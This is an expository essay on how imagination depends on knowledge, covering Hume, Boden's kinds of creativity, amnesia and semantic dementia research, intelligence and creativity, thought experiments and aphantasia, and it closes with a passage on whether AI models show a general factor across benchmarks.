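Hume gave two arguments that our ideas come from experience. First, any idea, however grand, can be broken down into simple ideas that copy earlier experiences. Even the idea of God, he said, comes from noticing goodness and wisdom in our own minds and enlarging them without limit. Second, people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it, so a man born blind has no idea of colour.

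Hume then gave an exception himself. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and someone lays out all the others from darkest to lightest. The man will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the other pairs do. Hume believed the man could imagine the missing shade, though he had never seen it, but thought the case too unusual to justify changing the rule.

This case deserves more attention than that. The man can fill the gap only because he knows how the shades are ordered. If he had seen only one shade of blue, he wouldn't notice a gap. Similarly, in 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev found a gap below silicon in his table of the elements and predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 72. Germanium, discovered fifteen years later, has an atomic weight of 72.6. So imagination can go beyond the things a person has encountered, but it does so by using knowledge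 of how those things are related.

The argument about blindness works for mental pictures but not for everything imagination includes. A woman blind from birth can learn from conversation that snow is white and that orange is closer to red than to blue. She could write a story in which a hunter spots a fugitive's red coat in the snow, and sighted readers would find nothing wrong with it.

Hume's other argument is hard to apply to abstract ideas. For example, it isn't clear which experiences the idea of the square root of minus one could be copied from. Mathematicians reached that idea by changing a rule.

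### Combining ideas and changing rules

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which need different kinds of knowledge.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the golden mountain does. Knowledge supplies the ideas, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Someone with 1,000 ideas can make 499,500 pairs, and someone with 2,000 can make almost two million. But nearly all the pairs are useless, and considering the first half million for a minute each would take almost a year without sleep. Knowledge therefore also has to help choose which pairs to consider.

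Exploratory creativity looks for new possibilities within a set of rules, such as those of chess, the sonnet or English grammar. The person has to know the rules but needn't be able to state them. Four-year-olds produce sentences nobody has said before, though they can't explain any grammar.

Transformational creativity changes a rule, so that people can think of things that the old rules excluded. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century had a formula for solving cubic equations, but it sometimes called for the square root of a negative number, which by their rules didn't exist. One such equation is:

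x³ = 15x + 4

Rafael Bombelli could see that 4 is a solution of x³ = 15x + 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. But the formula for cubic equations gave the solution as the cube root of 2 + 11√−1 plus the cube root of 2 − 11√−1. In a book of 1572, he calculated with √−1 as if it were an ordinary number and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4.

To do this, Bombelli had to know the formula, the rule that prevented its use, and a correct answer to check the result against. Beginners can break rules too, for instance by moving a chess rook diagonally, but this usually doesn't improve the game.

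Boden's three kinds of creativity overlap, since Bombelli's step also combined two familiar ideas, square roots and negative numbers. The division is still useful because it explains why nobody can say how much knowledge creativity needs in general. A striking metaphor may need only words that every adult knows, while changing a rule of algebra takes years of study.

### Imagining a beach without a hippocampus

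Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (memory of particular events, such as last Tuesday's dinner) from semantic memory (general knowledge, such as what a restaurant is). Semantic memory is much the same as crystallised knowledge. Brain damage can impair one kind of memory far more than the other, so researchers can ask which kind imagination depends on.

In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five men with damage to both hippocampi, a pair of structures deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. The men had lost much of their episodic memory but kept their general knowledge from before the damage. The study compared each man with two healthy controls of the same age, education and IQ.

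The researchers read out ten situations, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and asked the participants to imagine being there and describe it. Three of the situations, such as next Christmas, could happen to the participant. The researchers told participants to invent something new and not to describe a memory. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Patients | Controls |
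|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| People and objects mentioned | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Sensory descriptions | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Thoughts, feelings and actions | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Where things were | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| How well the scene held together | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Participants' own rating of how clearly they saw it (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The patients could name things that belong on a beach, but they said much less about where anything was and tended to report separate images instead of a whole scene. Giving one patient photographs of suitable objects, along with a sound and a smell, didn't improve his scores, so the problem doesn't seem to have been a lack of things to imagine.

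An intelligence test would not have detected this impairment. The patients' average verbal IQ was 103 and the controls' was 104, yet the patients' imagined scenes scored almost 40 percent lower for richness.

The study was small, and the main scorer knew which participants were patients. A second scorer, who didn't know, rechecked two of the fifteen participants and gave similar marks. One of the five patients, known as P01, had no trouble imagining scenes despite severe amnesia.

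In *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010) asked five people with hippocampal damage, and a sixth with much larger damage around the hippocampus, to recount events from the distant and recent past and to imagine plausible events in the near future. All six imagined the future normally, and the researchers concluded that this ability doesn't depend on the hippocampus.

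One possible explanation for the conflict is that Squire's patients weren't really amnesic. Mullally and Maguire (2014) argue this in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, saying that the patients' memory problems were mild and their performance didn't differ significantly from the controls'. Eleanor Maguire helped to run the 2007 study, so this is one side's account, and it doesn't fit the sixth patient, whose memory for recent events was markedly impaired. Mullally and Maguire's stronger evidence is seven new amnesic patients who showed the same problem as the original group. One patient said of an attempt, "There is no scene in front of me here."

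The amount of surviving tissue may matter too. P01 had lost about half the volume of his hippocampi, but part of what remained became active when he imagined scenes. The tasks also differed. People who are allowed to choose their own future event can pick a familiar one, such as Sunday lunch at a daughter's house, and get most of it from memory or general knowledge. They have to construct more of the scene when asked to imagine a castle or a tropical bay.

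Schacter, Addis and Szpunar (2017) wrote in *Escaping the Past* that researchers were still debating why the results differed. But that debate is about what the hippocampus does, and it casts little doubt on whether imagination depends on memory. The patients in Squire's hippocampal group remembered their distant past normally, so they had decades of events to draw on even if they didn't need a hippocampus to imagine next week.

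### Reassembling memories

Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis to explain why memory and imagination would be connected. In their view, the brain stores the details of an event and puts them together again each time the person remembers it, rather than replaying a recording. To imagine a dinner next week, someone might take a friend's face from one memory, a restaurant from another and an argument from a third. This lets people try out a plan without the risk of carrying it out.

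The same flexibility makes memory unreliable, because details can end up in the wrong combination. In some experiments, people who built imaginary events from pieces of real memories later mistook some of those events for real ones.

Brain scans support the theory, though not conclusively. In a 2007 experiment, Addis and colleagues showed people a cue word such as "dress" and asked them to remember a past event or imagine a future one. Participants pressed a button once they had an event in mind, then filled in the details. Both tasks activated much the same brain regions, including the left hippocampus. The right hippocampus was active only while people were first putting together a future event, which is when they should be recombining details if the theory is right.

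In another experiment that year, Karl Szpunar and colleagues scanned people as they imagined events such as a birthday party, involving either themselves or Bill Clinton. The hippocampus was no more active for the personal events. Schacter and colleagues suggest that imagining Clinton also requires recombining details. That is plausible, but it means that neither result could easily have counted against the theory. Scans also show only that a region is active during a task, not that it is needed.

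Experiments in which people practise remembering details give more direct evidence that doing so helps them imagine. *Evaluating the effects of episodic and semantic memory induction procedures* describes earlier work in which people practised recalling an event in detail before imagining new ones. They then gave more details about the imagined events than people who had done a control task. A few minutes of practice can't have given them new memories, so it probably changed how they used the ones they had.

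Maguire and Demis Hassabis have a rival theory, that the hippocampus builds the space in which a scene takes place. It fits the beach experiment well. It also fits an odd result in the review *Shaping the Space*, in which patients with hippocampal damage who had seen a photograph could name things that might lie just outside it, but couldn't say where those things would be in relation to the scene.

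Both theories predict that the patients will have trouble assembling a scene, so telling the theories apart requires testing whether patients can recombine ideas when no scene is needed. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients to think about how past events might have turned out differently. The patients could take a story apart, add new elements and change the order of events about as well as healthy people. This favours the scene theory over any claim that the hippocampus handles all recombination. But Schacter and Addis make a narrower claim about personal events, and the stories in this test weren't personal memories. To explain the conflicting patient studies, they suggest that different parts of the hippocampus do different jobs, such as retrieving details and recombining them, so patients with different damage should have different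 problems.

### Losing general knowledge

Semantic dementia is almost the reverse of amnesia. It gradually destroys general knowledge, including what words mean and what objects are for, but leaves memory for recent events fairly intact. If imagining the future needed only details from past events, people with semantic dementia should be good at it.

In *Considering the role of semantic memory in episodic future thinking*, Irish, Addis and colleagues (2012) tested 11 people with semantic dementia, 11 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy people. They asked everyone to recall three events from the past year and imagine three new ones in the next year. The Alzheimer's patients did badly at both. Those with semantic dementia recalled recent events relatively well but did much worse than healthy people at imagining new ones.

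Irish and Piguet (2013) report in *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* that when patients with semantic dementia were asked to describe new future events, 80 percent of the events they described had already happened to them in full. The patients also added details from unrelated past events.

Irish and colleagues conclude that general knowledge provides a scaffold for the details of an imagined event. To imagine a wedding next summer, a person has to know roughly what happens at weddings. Without that knowledge, memories of a church, a cake and a dancing uncle remain separate. A remembered wedding needs less support because its parts are already in order.

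Difficulty with words probably doesn't explain the patients' trouble imagining the future, since they also had to describe the past aloud and managed that. Some of them may have misunderstood the word "new" in the instructions, which would account for some of the recycled events. The hippocampus also shrinks in semantic dementia, at least as much as in Alzheimer's disease at a comparable stage. The scans suggest that this wasn't the main cause, because the patients who were worst at imagining the future had the most shrinkage in the parts of the temporal lobes that support general knowledge. This is only moderate evidence, because it comes from just 11 patients.

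Even so, semantic dementia provides the best evidence that imagination needs knowledge in the ordinary sense. The amnesia studies mainly concern memory of events, and someone could lose that and still know a great deal. People with semantic dementia keep many of their recent memories but lose general knowledge, and most of them can no longer imagine a new event by combining old ones.

### Creativity and intelligence in healthy people

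Most research on healthy people uses tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different answers instead of one correct one. In the best-known test, people have a few minutes to think of unusual uses for a brick. Researchers score the ideas for fluency (how many there are) and originality.

Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people. The average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25, so they share about 6 percent of their variance. An earlier survey had found 0.17, but most of the increase comes from correcting for unreliable tests. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers told people to be creative, gave the task as a test and scored originality.

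It made no difference whether the intelligence test measured fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge or general ability. Knowledge and reasoning therefore seem to be about equally related to these creativity scores, and both relations are weak.

Intelligence test scores correlate even more weakly with creative achievement outside the laboratory. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies. The correlation was higher for achievement in science than in the arts. We would expect this if original work in science requires more formal learning, but scientists may also simply be better at the kind of puzzles in intelligence tests.

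Creativity could still depend on knowledge despite these low correlations. Every adult who takes the brick test knows what a brick is, so that knowledge can't explain why some people do better than others, just as knowing physics couldn't explain the differences among the imaginary physicists. A person with advanced semantic dementia might not know what a brick is, and would then have no answers.

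How people connect their knowledge may matter more than what they know. Yoed Kenett and colleagues (2014) asked people to say what came to mind when they heard each of 96 words. They then drew one network for a more creative group and one for a less creative group, linking two words when people's associations to them were similar. The more creative group's network had fewer steps between words and was less clearly divided into clusters. A person with a network like this could get from "brick" to "doorstop" or "pillow for a statue" without going through a long chain of building materials.

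Group networks can hide differences between individuals, so Mathias Benedek, Kenett and colleagues (2017) had people judge how closely pairs of words were related and drew a network for each person. More creative people again had shorter paths between words, but only when the researchers kept every link above a certain strength. The relation disappeared when they gave everyone's network the same number of links, so creative people may simply have been more willing to call two words related. They were also better at retrieving many words quickly, which suggests that creativity depends on how well people search their memory as well as on how it is structured. Even a reliable relation wouldn't show that the structure of the network makes people more creative, since years of playing with ideas might create the connections.

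### Is there an intelligence threshold for creativity?

According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity increases with intelligence up to a point, usually put at an IQ of 120, after which more intelligence doesn't help. Researchers used to test this by splitting participants at 120 and calculating a correlation for each group.

That method can find a threshold where none exists. Suppose a person's creativity is equally likely to take any value between zero and their percentile rank for intelligence, so someone at the 40th percentile can score anything from 0 to 40. Average creativity is then always half the person's rank, so it rises steadily across the whole range. But the correlation between intelligence and creativity is 0.65 among the bottom nine-tenths of people and only 0.05 among the top tenth, which starts at an IQ of about 119. The correlation is so low in the top tenth because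 intelligence hardly varies there, while creativity still varies widely.

In the example, intelligence is necessary for high creativity, since nobody at the 40th percentile can score 90, but there is no point at which extra intelligence stops helping. People often confuse being necessary with having such a threshold. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (2020) criticizes this confusion, calling the threshold a mistaken translation of the older claim that intelligence is "necessary but not sufficient". It reports two studies that used several better methods and found no threshold.

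Other studies have found thresholds, but at different IQs. Emanuel Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) fitted two straight lines to data from 297 people and calculated where the lines met. This was at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for producing two original ideas, and 120 for a stricter measure of originality. They found no threshold for creative achievement, which continued to rise with intelligence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, studied 568 Chinese children and found thresholds of 109 for the number and variety of ideas and 117 for originality. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026) puts the threshold near 102.

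IQ thresholds of 85, 102 and 120 can't all be the point at which intelligence stops mattering for creativity. Jauk and colleagues sensibly suggest that harder tasks have higher thresholds, but then the threshold reflects the task. If a test lasts only two minutes, people who think of ideas quickly will run out of time to say them, and the scores will level off whether or not creativity does. Real achievement shows no threshold, which fits this explanation.

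### When expertise gets in the way

Knowledge can also make a problem harder. Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) describes three experiments with puzzles in which people see three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. Some of the puzzles were designed to mislead people who knew a lot about baseball. For example, the answer to "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but a baseball fan immediately thinks of "home plate". "Home" also goes with "broken", which makes the mistake more tempting, but it doesn't go with "shot".

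Baseball experts solved fewer of these misleading puzzles than people who knew little about baseball. The experts still had trouble when Wiley warned them that their knowledge might mislead them. Greater working memory usually helps with such puzzles, but it didn't help the experts on the misleading ones. The wrong answer seems to come to an expert's mind so easily that deciding to ignore it isn't enough.

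Wiley designed the puzzles to mislead experts, so the results show that expertise can block a solution, but not how often it does. If the third word had been "rest", the expert's first guess, "home", would have been right. Experts rely on such guesses because they are usually right in their own field.

Chess players show the same effect in a skill they have spent years learning. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) gave strong players positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the shortest win. Many found the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one, though they could find it in a similar position where the familiar sequence didn't work. The best players were much less likely to make this mistake. Knowing a familiar solution can therefore keep players from seeing a better one, but greater knowledge can overcome this, perhaps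 because the best players know more alternatives or have learned to keep looking.

Another remedy is to ask somebody else. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, found that working in a pair could help with the baseball puzzles. Something similar may happen in science. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* examined 230 solutions from a website where organisations post scientific problems for anyone to solve. People whose expertise was further from the problem's field produced more creative solutions, provided that they searched in a focused way. These outsiders had expertise of their own and knew enough to send in a solution, so the result suggests that a field can benefit from knowledge it doesn't already have, not that it benefits from ignorance.

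### Which knowledge is necessary?

Different kinds of imagining need different knowledge. An amnesic patient, D.B., couldn't imagine his own future, but he could describe problems the world might face, such as global warming. Eight other amnesic patients could name such problems but struggled to elaborate on them. Apparently, general knowledge is enough to imagine the world's future roughly, but imagining one's own future in detail also requires memories of events.

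One kind of knowledge may sometimes replace another. People whose hippocampi were damaged in early childhood can often describe imagined scenes, and Mullally and Maguire think they work the scenes out from general knowledge without really seeing them. For instance, a person can infer that a beach has sand between the sea and the car park. The evidence is shaky, because two groups tested the same patient, H.C., and disagreed. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports the favourable result. If the substitution is real, listeners can't always tell from a normal-sounding description whether the speaker imagined the scene in the usual way.

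All imagining requires some knowledge, but no specific body of knowledge has proved necessary for all of it. How much a person needs depends on the task. Almost everyone knows enough to think of a new use for a brick, and reading an encyclopedia entry on bricks probably wouldn't help much. Hardly anyone in 1572 knew enough to do what Bombelli did. Extra knowledge helps most when a new idea has to fit many existing facts, and is most likely to do harm when a problem resembles a familiar one but has a different answer.

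## What does knowledge take from imagination?

People use imagination to work out things they haven't observed, such as whether a jump is safe or what would have happened if they had left home earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether imagining something can justify believing it. But even the sceptics accept that imagination suggests many of the ideas that people go on to test.

### Kant on perception

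In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant wrote that "imagination is a necessary ingredient of perception itself". He thought psychologists had missed this because they believed that imagination only reproduces past experiences and that the senses deliver complete pictures of objects.

Someone walking round a house sees one or two walls at a time. To perceive a single solid house, they have to keep the front in mind while looking at the side, and expect a back wall that is still out of view. Kant counted this as imagination because it represents something the senses aren't supplying at that moment. We notice it mainly when it goes wrong, as when a visitor to a film set walks round a house and finds only a painted front with planks behind it.

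*Defining imagination* extends a similar idea to thinking in general, proposing that imagination is the mechanism people use to fill gaps whenever they go beyond what they directly know or perceive. If so, almost everything we know about the world involves some imagination. But this depends partly on how we define the word. People don't choose to expect the back wall, so someone who reserves "imagination" for deliberate acts would call the same process perception. It is more informative to ask what people can learn by imagining something on purpose.

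### Judging a jump

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the basic function of imagination is to give us knowledge, mostly about ordinary practical matters. In *Collective Imagining*, he describes a procedure for answering questions like "If I do this, what will happen?" For example, a hiker with a heavy pack might reach a stream and wonder whether she can jump it.

1. She supposes that she jumps.
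2. She develops the supposition using what she knows. The bank is muddy, the run-up is short, and she has never jumped far with a pack on. She finds that she expects to land in the water.
3. She drops the supposition and keeps the result: "If I jump, I'll land in the water."
4. She changes one detail and tries again. This time she throws the pack across first, and she expects to reach the other side.

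Williamson calls this offline updating. If the hiker had seen someone with a heavy pack take off from that bank, she would have expected a splash. When she imagines the jump, she uses the same habits of expectation but starts from a supposition instead of an observation. She learns without jumping that she would land in the water, and can tell the hikers behind her. In Big Questions Online's *How Can Imagination Change the World?*, Williamson adds that his cats sometimes seem to rehearse a difficult jump before trying it.

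The same procedure works for the past. Williamson points out that to learn from a mistake, people have to know that things would have turned out better if they had acted differently. They can't observe this, because they didn't act differently.

### How can we learn from something we control?

In their collection *Knowledge Through Imagination* (2016), Amy Kind and Peter Kung ask how people can use imagination both to escape from reality, as in daydreams, and to learn about it, as in planning. A reviewer of the book, in *knowledge through imagination*, doubted that this was puzzling, since people also use their eyes both to enjoy films and to learn about their surroundings. The reviewer thought a better question was how people can learn from imagination when they control what they imagine. People can choose to imagine a carnival, but they can't see one just by choosing to. If a hiker can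 imagine landing a jump safely whenever she likes, why should imagining it tell her anything about the real jump?

Several contributors to *Knowledge through Imagination* reply that we control only part of what we imagine, as Kasaki and Miyazono (2016) summarise in their review of the same title. Peter Langland-Hassan argues that an intention starts an imagined sequence, which then develops through regular patterns of inference, without further choice, until the person steps in again. The hiker chooses to imagine jumping but doesn't choose to expect a splash. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson argues that what people can imagine is limited by what they could experience.

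In *Imagining Under Constraints*, Kind (2016) accepts that people can ignore reality when they imagine. But to learn from imagining, they must start from the situation as it really is (the reality constraint) and let it change only as it really would (the change constraint). The hiker could picture herself floating across, but she would know that this broke the change constraint. Kind concludes that people who are free to imagine anything can still limit themselves to the facts.

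This answers the objection about control, but it doesn't show that people usually meet the constraints. Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, point to experiments in which people don't. When psychologists asked people to predict the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube, many, including some who had studied physics, thought it would keep curving, when in fact it goes straight. In another experiment, people watched two objects collide and judged which was heavier. They were right up to 95 percent of the time when both objects had been moving, but less than 30 percent of the time in some versions where one had been still.

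Hikers may be better at judging whether they can jump a stream than people are at predicting how a ball in a curved tube will move. People have been jumping since childhood and find out at once whether they judged the distance correctly, but few have ever checked a prediction about the ball. Still, Kinberg and Levy are right that nobody has established where imagination is reliable, so a few familiar successes don't prove much.

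Heidi Maibom suggests that people can also mispredict their own behavior because, when they imagine what they would do, they are really deciding what they should do. She notes that people readily imagine helping an old man who is lying in the street, but often don't help when other bystanders are present.

Williamson also argues that imagination evolved because it alerts creatures to dangers and opportunities. Imagination could have evolved for this reason and still be wrong most of the time. An animal that imagines a predator whenever the grass moves will usually be mistaken, but it may live longer than one that waits for better evidence.

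### Is it imagination or just reasoning?

Kind's example of an exceptional imaginer is the engineer Nikola Tesla, who said he built and improved machines in his mind and that they always worked when he made them. Kinberg and Levy reply that Tesla also announced many inventions that he never produced. Tesla said that his early ideas had almost always been wrong, because he could picture a machine clearly but knew too little about the principles involved. Learning more engineering helped him in a way that better pictures would not have.

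Kinberg and Levy argue more generally that when imagining follows good rules, it is simply hypothetical reasoning, and the rules justify the answer. Likewise, someone who does a sum on paper doesn't gain a special kind of "knowledge via paper". Mallozzi similarly objects in *Imagination, Inference, and Apriority* that Williamson hasn't separated imagination without mental pictures from ordinary inference.

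This is a good objection to calling imagination a separate source of justification, but a weaker one to saying that knowledge depends on imagination. Most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, even though the rules of arithmetic make the answer right. Kinberg and Levy also don't doubt that hypothetical reasoning produces knowledge, and such reasoning counts as imagination if imagining includes considering hypotheses.

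In *Imagination Through Knowledge*, Spaulding uses a narrower definition, on which imagining must resemble seeing or hearing. She argues that imagination in this sense produces ideas, but people need other abilities to evaluate them. For example, someone who sees John teasing Mary can imagine that John dislikes her, that he wants her attention, or that he is bored. But the observer needs to know something about John, or at least about people, to tell which motive is the real one.

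### Galileo's falling stones

Thought experiments are a harder case, because scientists have used them to reach conclusions about nature without making any new observations. Galileo used one in *Two New Sciences* (1638) to attack Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster, so that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4.
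2. Tie the stones together. The small one should hold the large one back, and the large one should pull the small one along, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8.
3. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone.
4. By line 1, then, the pair should fall faster than 8.
5. The pair can't fall both slower and faster than 8, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Galileo rejected the first.

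Galileo concluded that stones of the same material fall at the same speed, whatever their size. This follows if speed depends only on weight. Two equal stones fall equally fast, and by line 2 tying them together makes no difference, so a stone of twice the weight must fall at the same speed too. The same argument works for any number of stones.

The philosopher James Robert Brown went further and wrote that Galileo had shown that all bodies fall at the same speed. Schrenk (2004) disagrees in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, and a simple example supports him. If denser materials fell faster regardless of weight, a lead ball tied to a wooden one would have an intermediate density and fall at an intermediate speed, without contradiction. Galileo himself believed something like this density theory when he was young. The thought experiment therefore refutes one wrong theory but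 fails to rule out at least one other.

Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that thought experiments in science are "merely picturesque argumentation". The numbered list supports him, because a reader doesn't need to picture any stones to check whether the conclusion follows. His view also explains why thought experiments are worth using even though they sometimes mislead. Like other arguments, they are reliable when their assumptions are true and their steps are sound.

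Tamar Szabó Gendler disagrees, arguing in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary situation can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information couldn't. She might be right. For example, a defender of Aristotle could say that two stones tied together are still two bodies, so line 1 doesn't apply to the pair until they become one. Logic doesn't rule this out. But if we imagine replacing the string with a rope, then glue, then cement, it is very hard to believe that the stones would suddenly speed up at some point in this series.

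Norton could turn this into another premise, that how firmly two bodies are joined doesn't affect how fast they fall, and the result would again be an ordinary argument. But hardly anyone has that premise ready before thinking about the stones. People seem to find it by imagining the case, using experience with objects that they have never put into words. Stuart's *Epistemology of Experimental Imagination* discusses Margot Strohminger's related suggestion that we intuitively expect the pair to fall slower than the large stone, but on reflection expect it to fall faster.

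Premises we find this way can be false. Line 2, for example, is false in air, though it seems obvious. Two identical paper cake cases fall at the same speed when dropped separately, so by line 2 they should also fall at that speed when one is inside the other. But the nested pair falls about 1.4 times as fast, because it has twice the weight and meets about the same air resistance. So Norton seems to be right about what justifies Galileo's conclusion, and Gendler about how people come to accept some of the premises.

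Einstein's best-known thought experiment also depended on what he knew. He recalled that at 16 he imagined chasing a beam of light at its own speed. He would have seen a light wave standing still, which he thought impossible. Norton, in *Chasing a Beam of Light*, finds it hard to see why this would have troubled physicists of the time, who believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Under their theory, a fast enough observer could see a frozen wave, and nobody had moved fast enough to check.

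Norton thinks the thought experiment works better against emission theories, on which the speed of light depends on the speed of its source. On those theories, even someone standing still could meet a frozen wave if the lamp were moving away fast enough, but there was no sign of such waves in experience or in the accepted equations for light. The mental picture is the same in both cases, so Einstein needed to know the theories to work out which of them it counted against.

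### Remembering and rehearsing

If Schacter and Addis are right, remembering is a kind of reconstruction, so even knowledge that comes from memory depends partly on imagination. One sign of this is boundary extension, in which people who have seen a close-up photograph often remember it as showing more of the surroundings than it did. The surroundings they add usually match the real scene, since a fence, for example, normally continues past the edge of a picture.

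*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) describes a computer model of memory and imagination. One part of the model, which represents the hippocampus, stores events and replays them to train a second part to recreate each event from a compact description. After training, the model can store the unusual details of an event and fill in the predictable ones. It can also produce scenes that never happened, and it makes errors like boundary extension. The model shows that one mechanism could support both memory and imagination, but not that the brain works this way.

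Memory can still be a source of knowledge even though it fills in details. As *Why might animals remember?* puts it, "reconstruction and unreliability are not the same thing". Psychologists can reliably produce false memories with procedures designed for the purpose, but we can't infer from this how often people misremember what they had for breakfast.

People can also improve a skill by imagining themselves practicing it, an effect that *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum* describes as well documented. *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery* suggests this works because the brain predicts what a movement will do and, even when the movement is only imagined, can compare that prediction with the intended result. A tennis player who imagines a serve going into the net can correct her plan. But without a real ball to show whether her prediction was right,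 she can't discover errors that arise only when her muscles carry out the movement.

People can change their preferences in a similar way. Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, had people repeatedly choose between acquaintances and then imagine meeting them. The participants came to prefer the acquaintances they had imagined unexpectedly good encounters with. This is clearly learning, but it may not be knowledge, because the acquaintances hadn't done anything. The participants were either drawing on what they already knew about them or misleading themselves.

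### Knowing without mental pictures

Some people can't form mental pictures at will. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015, and the term also covers people with very weak imagery. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* puts the share of people affected at about 2 to 5 percent. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton had already noticed that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation", which suggests that knowledge doesn't require vivid mental pictures.

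*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment in which Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example to say whether "beaver" or "fox" is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else, but slower at every kind of comparison except those about spatial layouts.

One explanation is that they form images without being aware of them. In another study, a person with aphantasia did as well as others on a memory task that seemed to need imagery, but did worse when it required great precision. The person may have used another method that was good enough for the easier questions. Either way, people can know how a beaver compares with a fox without consciously picturing them. The results don't show whether they can do so without any imagery at all.

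Aphantasia seems to make some knowledge less detailed. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* compared 14 people with lifelong aphantasia with 16 others of similar age, education and intelligence. Those with aphantasia reported fewer visual details when they remembered events from their lives, and were less confident in those memories. Someone with aphantasia might know who came to her wedding but not what colour the flowers were.

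Imagination in the broad sense doesn't need pictures. Williamson notes that people asked to imagine what government Syria will have in ten years may not picture anything. So aphantasia is good evidence that people can have knowledge without voluntary mental pictures, but not that they can have it without imagination.

### How strong is the two-way dependence?

Imagining always uses some knowledge, but people can know some things without using imagination, at least if we leave out the automatic imagination that Kant found in perception. For example, someone can memorise the height of Mount Everest without imagining anything.

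Explaining, predicting and testing all require imagination in the broad sense, though not mental pictures. A farmer who says that drought ruined her crop implies that it would have done better with more rain, so she has to consider a season that never happened. To predict next year's harvest, she has to represent something that doesn't exist yet. To test whether a new fertiliser works, she has to consider what she would see if it did and what she would see if it didn't, and only one of these can be the real situation.

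Knowledge and imagination can therefore help each other. The farmer uses her knowledge of plants to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and she learns more about plants by testing those possibilities. Big Think's *Essential Imagination* quotes Williamson as saying that knowledge, "far from limiting imagination, enables it to serve its central function".

One person's knowledge can depend on another person's imagination. A student can learn from a textbook that all bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum, relying on experiments that other people thought of. But if the textbook doesn't mention the Moon, she must use her own imagination to work out what would happen if an astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather there.

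## Do AI systems have a general factor?

AI systems do have a general factor in the statistical sense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and a single factor usually explains more of the variation among models than among people. But newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would produce a strong factor. Controlling for size or release date weakens the factor but doesn't remove it, and nobody has shown what causes the part that remains.

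### Models as test-takers

To look for a general factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns. The rest of the analysis is much the same as Spearman's analysis of schoolboys.

A general factor describes a group of models, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular model has one. This makes it different from artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI system about as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work. A group of bad models can have a strong general factor if some of them are consistently better than others. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no general factor, because their scores would not differ.

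### From three factors to one

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The factors were comprehension (answering questions about a passage, for example), reasoning, and language modelling (predicting text). Together they explained 82 percent of the variance. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

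Of the three factors, comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could still underlie all three. The study had few models for so many tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly, reaching 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is usually acceptable. However, a second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly, so the three factors probably did not arise by chance.

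Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor explained about 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

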